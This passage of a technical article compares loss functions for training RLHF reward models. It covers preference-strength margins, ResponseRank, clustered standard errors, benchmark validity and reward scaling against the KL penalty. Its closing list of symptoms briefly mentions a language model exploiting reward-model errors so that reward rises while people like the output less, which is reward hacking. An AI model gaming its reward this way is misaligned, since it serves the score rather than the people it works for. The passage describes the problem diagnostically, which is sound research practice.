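| Preference over preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
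| Preference over preferences, random | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Random sampling gave the best generated text, but its win rate was only about a point above that of margins taken directly from the scores, and the confidence intervals overlap. Iterative sampling raised test accuracy by 8 points, but the gain probably doesn't come from the strength labels, because accuracy went up slightly when the researchers replaced them with random ones. That replacement lowered the win rates and the correlations with the score differences for both sampling methods, so the original labels carried useful information for generation.

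In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared the strength of 5,000 preferences from the same dataset. Its judgments matched the order of the score differences 75.4% of the time. Using these judgments gave a win rate of 62.2%, against 56.9% for margins taken from the scores. On AlpacaEval 2 the two methods reached 11.1% and 10.4% respectively, a difference well within the error, and the methods did not really differ on RewardBench.

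Chittepu and colleagues also report a win rate of 77%, compared with 60% for the baseline, when training on 7,500 preferences. This required four or eight comparisons per preference, and so four or eight times as many updates as the baseline. With one comparison per preference, random sampling had a win rate of 57%, lower than the baseline's. On the full dataset, the baselines still had lower win rates after a second epoch. The researchers don't report the same check for the small dataset, where extra training may have had more effect.

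No human compared the strength of two preferences in any of these experiments. A person would have to read two prompts and four completions, then decide, for example, whether the better recipe beats its rival by more than the better legal answer beats its own. These comparisons avoid differences in how labellers use a rating scale, but people may agree on them no more than they agree on grades. A small pilot that measures agreement should come before any large data collection.

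### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank can use signals that the labelling process already produces to rank several comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. It places an anchor with a fixed score of 0 below them, then applies the Plackett–Luce loss, using the preferred completion's lead in each comparison as that comparison's score. Ranking every comparison above the anchor trains the model to score the preferred completion higher, and the order of the comparisons trains it to give stronger preferences larger leads.

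With a single comparison, the probability of ranking it above the anchor is $e^d/(e^d+1) = \sigma(d)$, so the loss reduces to the pairwise loss. A developer can therefore mix pairs with and without a strength signal.

For the cooking and legal pairs, the results are:

| | Legal preference is stronger | Cooking preference is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.061 | 1.550 |
| Push on the cooking lead | +0.101 | +0.724 |
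| Push on the legal lead | +0.444 | −0.325 |
| New leads after one step | Legal 2.088, cooking 0.703 | Legal 0.550, cooking 1.948 |

In the second case, the loss lowers the legal lead because the model has overestimated it. The preference-over-preferences loss can't do this. ResponseRank doesn't need a stop-gradient because, if the weaker preference's lead falls to zero, the anchor always pushes it up more strongly than the other comparison pushes it down.

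The method assumes that the signal orders comparisons correctly by preference strength, but not that it measures strength on any particular scale. The order may hold only among similar comparisons. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, but a fast labeller may spend less time on a near-tie than a slow one spends on an obvious choice. The researchers therefore divide the comparisons into groups, called *strata*, and rank them only within each group.

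In a simulation, response times were determined exactly by the true strength of preference and each annotator's speed. ResponseRank predicted 82.1% of choices correctly with one stratum per annotator and 73.3% with all annotators in one group. The plain pairwise loss, which ignored the times, reached 77.7%, so comparing times across annotators was worse than not using them.

The test on real labels used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs with four human labels each. The researchers tried three signals:

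- **Response time**, with strata by annotator and text length. Each ranking had at most two comparisons, to limit the effect of noise.
- **Stated strength**, which was either "slight" or "clear", with strata by annotator. A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different grade, so they got the plain pairwise loss.
- **Agreement among the four annotators**, without strata. A clear preference counted 1 and a slight one 0.5, with opposite preferences subtracted, and the total was divided by four. Two clear preferences and one slight one for the same completion, plus a tie, give 0.625.

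They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 30 times with each method, always taking the direction of the preference from one randomly chosen label per pair. The table shows accuracy on MultiPref after training on half the data, and the score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, after training on all of it.

| Method | MultiPref, half the data | RewardBench 2, all the data |
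|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss, three epochs | 71.2% | 52.6 |
| Pairwise loss, two epochs | 74.2% | 51.1 |
| ResponseRank, random order | – | 47.7 |
| ResponseRank, response time | 72.5% | 47.2 |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 74.3% | 53.2 |
| ResponseRank, agreement | 75.4% | 55.6 |

Agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3 points over the pairwise loss. Stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.414$). Response time did no better than a random order, and both were about 5 points worse than the pairwise loss. MultiPref's annotators also graded their preferences and wrote justifications, so the recorded time covers much more than the choice. A simpler labelling task might give more useful times, but this result is a good reason to test response times before training on them.

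Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the agreement-based method matched the pairwise loss's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs. But it needed four labels per pair to compute the agreement, so it used about 2.8 times as many labels as the pairwise baseline. The baseline also learned from one random label per pair, when the majority vote would have been more accurate. For a developer who already has several labels per pair, the more useful comparison would be with a pairwise loss trained on all of them, for example with soft labels equal to the vote shares.

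### Margins from the model's own scores

Some of these methods take part of the margin from the reward model itself, which risks reinforcing the model's existing preferences. The clearest case is a second method from Qin and colleagues, which needs no strength labels. It uses the average lead in the current batch as the margin for every pair whose lead is below that average, and applies the plain loss to the others.

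If the cooking and legal pairs formed a batch, the average lead would be 0.85. The cooking pair would get a margin of 0.85, which would raise the push on its scores from 0.378 to 0.587, while the legal pair's push would stay at 0.231. The method doesn't distinguish between a lead that is small because the model is wrong and one that is small because the two recipes are equally good. It therefore pushes hardest on some near-ties, which get no extra push from Llama 2's margin.

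If a developer applies the margin to every pair and lets the gradient flow through the average, the loss is lowest when all the leads are equal, even if they are all negative. The paper's formulas don't show a stop-gradient, so anyone implementing the method should add one to the average.

Accuracy still improved in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for a 410-million-parameter model on HH-RLHF, while a 7-billion-parameter model gained between 0.15 and 0.72 points. The margin adds no information about preference strength, so the gains must come from the model learning differently from the same labels, such as by training more on pairs with small leads.

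Newer work suggests that a larger average lead, which Qin and colleagues treat as a sign of a better reward model, isn't enough. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained scalar heads on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same UltraFeedback prompts. The size of the leads didn't fully explain the differences in accuracy, which also depended on how well the training comparisons connected to the kinds of completions in the test. A margin can increase the leads without supplying missing comparisons.

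The ten-model ensemble is less circular because its margins stay fixed while the new model trains, but it learned from the same labels. If the new model reproduces the ensemble's leads exactly, every pair has a loss of 0.693 and a push of 0.5, however strong the preference. Under the plain loss, a pair with a lead of 9.16 would get a push of only 0.0001. So if the ensemble gives long answers large leads only because they are long, the margin pushes the new model to make those leads even larger.

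Preference over preferences takes the size of the margin from the model but the order of strength from the labeller, who can contradict the model. ResponseRank takes only the order and learns all the sizes from it. Both are therefore less circular, provided the order is informative. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes back to graded labels. By default, grade $k$ has a margin of $k$, and a separate coefficient sets the overall scale. This keeps the model's scores out of the grades but again depends on annotators using the grades consistently.

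## Choosing a loss and checking that it helped

The form of the label usually narrows the choice to a few losses. The table lists the main assumption of each loss and a check that would show if that assumption fails.

| Label | Candidate loss | Main assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | Pairwise | One score per completion explains people's choices | Compare predicted and actual vote shares on pairs with several labels |
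| Pair with several votes | Pairwise, with vote shares as soft labels | The voters resemble the model's future users | Predict the votes of new labellers |
| Best of K | Softmax over all K | No set contains near-copies (IIA) | Test on separate pairs of clearly different completions |
| Best of K, or none | Softmax with an outside option | A score of zero means "just acceptable" | Have labellers accept or reject single completions |
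| Ranking | All pairs in one update | Dropping ties doesn't bias the remaining pairs | Retrain with ties as 50% labels and compare the spread of scores |
| Ranking | Plackett–Luce | Labellers pick from the top down, and IIA holds | Compare predicted odds with votes on separate pairs |
| Graded pair | Margin | All labellers use the grades alike | Measure calibration, and accuracy on near-ties |
| Graded pair | Scaled | Stronger preferences deserve more weight | Shuffle the grades within each labeller's pairs and retrain |
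| Graded pair | Learned thresholds | All labellers share one set of thresholds | Fit thresholds for each labeller and compare them |
| Pair with response time or another indirect signal | ResponseRank or an adaptive margin | The signal orders preferences by strength | Shuffle the signal within each group and retrain |

The shuffling checks take little work but are easy to forget. A loss that uses preference strength also changes how the model learns from the direction of each preference, so it can raise accuracy even when the strengths are meaningless. Random labels did this in the preference-over-preferences experiments. If shuffled grades work as well as real ones, the developer can stop paying for grades.

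### A fair comparison

A comparison of two losses should train both on identical data if they use the same kind of label, and on data that took equal time to label if they don't. Suppose a pilot finds that labellers take 2 minutes to judge a pair and 6 minutes to rank four completions. In 100 hours, they could judge 3,000 separate pairs or produce 1,000 rankings, which contain 6,000 pairs. Giving both formats 6,000 pairs would mean spending 200 hours on the separate pairs, twice as much as on the rankings.

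When the completions are equally good, a ranking of four split into pairs yields about as much information as 3.6 separate pairs. Ranking therefore gives more information per unit of time in this example, because it takes only three times as long as comparing one pair. But this calculation ignores the variety of prompts, and separate pairs cover three times as many prompts in the same time.

Both reward models must start from the same language model. In the experiments for *RewardBench 2*, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged maths better than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. A difference like that would hide the half-point gain Meta measured for its margin.

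The developer should tune each loss separately, with the same number of trials for each. A weight of 3 triples the gradient on a pair, so the best learning rate for the plain loss may be too high for the scaled one. The developer should choose settings on validation prompts and use the test prompts only once, at the end. A prompt, its reworded copies and all their completions should stay on the same side of the split.

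Several training runs with different random seeds are also necessary. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off a graph of their human evaluations because they had no estimate of the largest source of variance, randomness between training runs. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.85 points. Five runs of each loss reduce it to 0.38 points.

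### Why 6,000 test pairs can be worth 2,400

A test set of 1,000 prompts with four ranked completions each contains 6,000 pairs, but their results aren't independent. If the reward model misscores one completion, it can get three of that prompt's six pairs wrong, and on a prompt it handles poorly, it can get all six wrong. The formula for weighting long rankings in training also gives the effective number of independent test pairs, which is the total divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of pairs per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. Statisticians call this divisor the *design effect*.

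If $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 5 \times 0.3 = 2.5$, and the 6,000 pairs are equivalent to about 2,400 independent ones. At an accuracy of 65%, the standard error rises from 0.62 to 0.97 percentage points.

Ignoring the correlation between pairs from the same prompt can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a new loss gains 1 point, and the old and new reward models order 10% of the pairs differently. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.41 points, so the gain looks convincing at 2.4 standard errors. If the differences between the models have a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.65 points and the gain is only 1.5 standard errors.

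Longer rankings help little compared with more prompts. At the same correlation, ranking nine completions for each of the 1,000 prompts would give 36,000 pairs but only as much information as 3,130 independent ones. No number of pairs from 1,000 prompts could give more information than 3,333 independent pairs.

The correlation of 0.3 is assumed but plausible. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without this correction on real language-model evaluations. On a maths test that repeats each question in ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions per passage, it was three times as large.

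A developer can skip the estimate of $\rho$ and compute the error directly from the test results. For pair $i$ of prompt $c$, let $d_{ci}$ be 1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ pairs in total and an average difference of $\bar d$, Miller's formula for paired and clustered data is equivalent to

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Bigl(\sum_i (d_{ci} - \bar d)\Bigr)^2}$$

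Summing the differences within each prompt before squaring accounts for the correlation. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles such paired and clustered comparisons. The formula covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, and variation between seeds adds to it.

### What each measure can reveal

Average accuracy can hide a trade-off between easy and hard pairs, such as a gain on clear preferences and a loss on near-ties. Reporting accuracy for each grade of preference strength shows this trade-off. Accuracy by subject is also useful, because Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that a reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the quality of the language model trained with it better than its average performance did. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weak area during training.

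Accuracy ignores the size of the scores, so a developer should also check calibration, by grouping test pairs by the model's predicted probability and comparing each group with the labellers' choices. If labellers agree with only 70% of the predictions the model makes with 80% confidence, the score differences are about 1.6 times too large. Dividing every score by one constant, fitted on validation data, may fix this. If it does, the loss changed only the scale of the scores. Division won't fully correct the effect of a large margin, which stretches small score differences more than big ones.

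Kaufmann and colleagues propose another measure of size, the *Pearson distance correlation*. It takes many pairs of items and correlates the absolute gap in their true values with the absolute gap in their scores. Stretching or reversing all the scores leaves it unchanged, so a model that gets every pair backwards can still get a perfect 1. The measure is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. It also requires true values, which real preference data lacks, so outside simulations a developer needs a stand-in, such as vote shares from several labellers.

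In *best-of-N selection*, the language model generates $N$ completions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This tests the top of the score range, where a single overrated completion does the most harm. Frick and colleagues drew 32 answers to each question and plotted the quality of the chosen answer as $N$ grew. On a programming test, the curves for many reward models rose and then fell, because a larger set is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model scores far too high. Rescaling the scores doesn't change which completion is picked, so best-of-N can compare losses without correcting for scale.

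The final test is to train a language model with each reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026) compared four reward models this way, with the same prompts, starting model, settings and generation budget in every run. The reward models judged completions in pairs in a tournament, and each completion's reward was based on its rank. Using ranks removes differences in scale, but it would also remove whatever the model had learned from margins about how much better one completion is than another.

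### How well benchmarks predict the result

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Results there also depend on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among the right ones. This makes *RewardBench 2* one of the few public tests sensitive to the spread of rewards.

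The benchmark predicts best-of-N selection well. Across 113 reward models picking the best of 16 answers, its scores correlated at 0.87 with average results on seven other tests. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that higher benchmark scores went with larger best-of-N gains on code and maths.

These correlations are less helpful for choosing between losses. The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, while two models trained on the same data with different losses may differ by only a point or two. Even with a correlation of 0.87, the typical error in predicting a model's downstream result is about half the standard deviation across all the models.

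Benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning much less well. *RewardBench 2* trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with 17 different reward models. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, as long as they shared the language model's lineage and had trained on similar prompts. Reward models from a different lineage often did badly despite top scores. For each reward model, the paper reports the best checkpoint over a range of settings, which may have hidden some differences. It recommends using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model on one's own base model.

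Frick and colleagues found a stronger link. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by DPO with labels from nine reward models, then collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the resulting models. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the votes. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the votes, but with nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of that size runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes among these strong models. This is a reason to be cautious about the scaled loss and Skywork's eight losses, because their developers compared them on RewardBench.

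One explanation for the weak link is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the completions the language model is likely to produce for a prompt. If those completions all get nearly the same score, the training gradient is small and the language model improves slowly, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

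To demonstrate this, they took the reward model that defined the true reward in their experiment and compressed its scores without changing their order. Training with this perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than training with models that ordered only 59–66% of the language model's own completions correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with that accuracy. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. There were only six reward models, and the researchers built one of them to demonstrate the effect, so the exact figures mean little. In longer training, the less accurate models stopped helping sooner.

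*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) adds that some ranking errors do no harm. Its *harm-aware accuracy* excludes an error if the rejected completion still scores below the language model's average for that prompt, since training won't make such a completion more likely. In the running example, the average score is 0.5. Scoring B above A counts as an error because B gets 2, but swapping the scores of C and D wouldn't count because both are below average.

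They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but no version reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. As in the previous study, another reward model served as the truth, so the correlations might be different with human judgements.

The most recent evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which studies judges that write a verdict instead of returning a score. It compares story judges that reason before answering with ones that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but training on the direct judges' preferences produced the better writer in seven of eight matched settings. A larger judge decided which writer was better. It also answered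 directly and was trained by the same supervised method, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories as the direct judges. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

A benchmark that resembles the intended use may predict downstream results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers preferences that differ from person to person, reports a higher correlation with downstream results than other benchmarks in that area. For most developers, the practical course is to discard weak candidates using held-out accuracy and best-of-N, then train a language model with each of the remaining two or three.

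### Keeping scale out of the comparison

The best language model under the drift penalty multiplies the starting model's odds between two completions by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between their scores. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and a loss that spreads the scores out, as a margin does, lets the language model drift further at the same $\beta$. The developer may then credit the loss for an improvement that a smaller $\beta$ would also have produced, or blame it for damage that a larger $\beta$ would have prevented.

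InstructGPT shifts the scores without changing the gaps between them, so the balance between reward and penalty stays the same. Ziegler and colleagues normalised the scores to mean 0 and variance 1, which changes the gaps. They did this to keep the reward model's scale consistent across repeated retraining.

Suppose a second reward model gives A, B, C and D twice the scores of the first, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The table shows the factor by which training multiplies the odds of B over A if the four completions are the whole sample.

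| Scores | Adjustment | B's lead over A | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0, −1 | Shift only | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2, 4, 0, −2 | Shift only | 2 | 54.6 |
| 1, 2, 0, −1 | Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.894 | 6.0 |
| 2, 4, 0, −2 | Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.894 | 6.0 |

If we shift the rewards but don't rescale them, two reward models that differ only in scale produce very different language models. Scaling the rewards to a variance of 1 removes the difference.

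That normalisation has a weakness when the samples come from many prompts. The total variance includes differences in average score between prompts, which preference labels can't determine and which don't affect the best language model. Suppose two reward models both have a variance of 1 within each prompt, but their average scores vary between prompts with variances of 0 and 3. Their total variances are 1 and 4, so normalising halves the second model's score gaps within each prompt and in effect doubles its penalty. It is safer to draw several completions per prompt from the starting model and divide by the typical standard deviation within a prompt.

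Some training algorithms rescale the rewards anyway. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several completions per prompt and standardises their rewards within that group. Raychev and colleagues found that a bonus in their GRPO training code had practically no effect because it only multiplied all the rewards in a group by the same number, which standardisation cancels out. If the drift penalty is a separate term, as it was in their set-up, multiplying all the scores by a constant changes almost nothing, but changing the relative sizes of the gaps between them still matters.

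Even identical scores and an identical $\beta$ don't guarantee equal drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with different seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model, measured by the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the tuned model's completions, of the log ratio $\log(\pi/\rho)$ in the drift penalty, where $\rho$ is the starting model. In some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen divergence:

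$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)$$

The clip limits each change in $\beta$ to 2%. If the divergence stays well above the target, $\beta$ takes 35 steps to double.

The best way to compare reward models is to train policies with each one at several values of $\beta$ and plot the policies' quality, as judged by people or an independent model, against the divergence. Doubling a reward model's scores moves the policies along the same curve, because it has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A gap between two curves therefore reflects a difference in what the reward models learned.

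The developer should also decide in advance when to stop training. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, a language model trained with one reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A model trained with an untrained version of the same judge had a lower peak but a higher rating at that step, 542. Which judge did better therefore depends on whether the comparison uses the peak ratings or those at step 460.

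### Symptoms and likely causes

- Training accuracy rises while held-out accuracy stalls or falls. The model is probably memorising completions, often because pairs from one ranking are scattered across updates or training has gone on for too many epochs.
- Held-out accuracy is steady but held-out loss rises. The scores are growing too large. If dividing them by a constant doesn't bring the loss back down, look for a few confident mistakes, which may be wrong labels.
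- Accuracy is good on best-of-four choices and poor on direct pairs. Similar completions are probably splitting the vote.
- Accuracy improves on clear preferences and drops on near-ties. The margin is too large, or some labellers use the top grade too freely.
- Validation results are excellent but accuracy on new prompts is poor. Check whether completions for the same prompt ended up on both sides of the split.
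- Best-of-N quality falls as $N$ grows. The reward model overrates some rare kind of completion, and reading the winners at large $N$ usually shows which.
- The tuned language model hardly differs from the starting model. Its completions get nearly equal scores within each prompt, or $\beta$ is too large for the scale of the scores.
- One loss makes the language model drift much further at the same $\beta$. Compare the spread of scores within prompts before crediting or blaming the loss.
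- The reward keeps rising while people like the output less. The language model is exploiting errors in the reward model. A stronger penalty or an earlier stop limits the damage, and fresh labels on the new completions address the cause.
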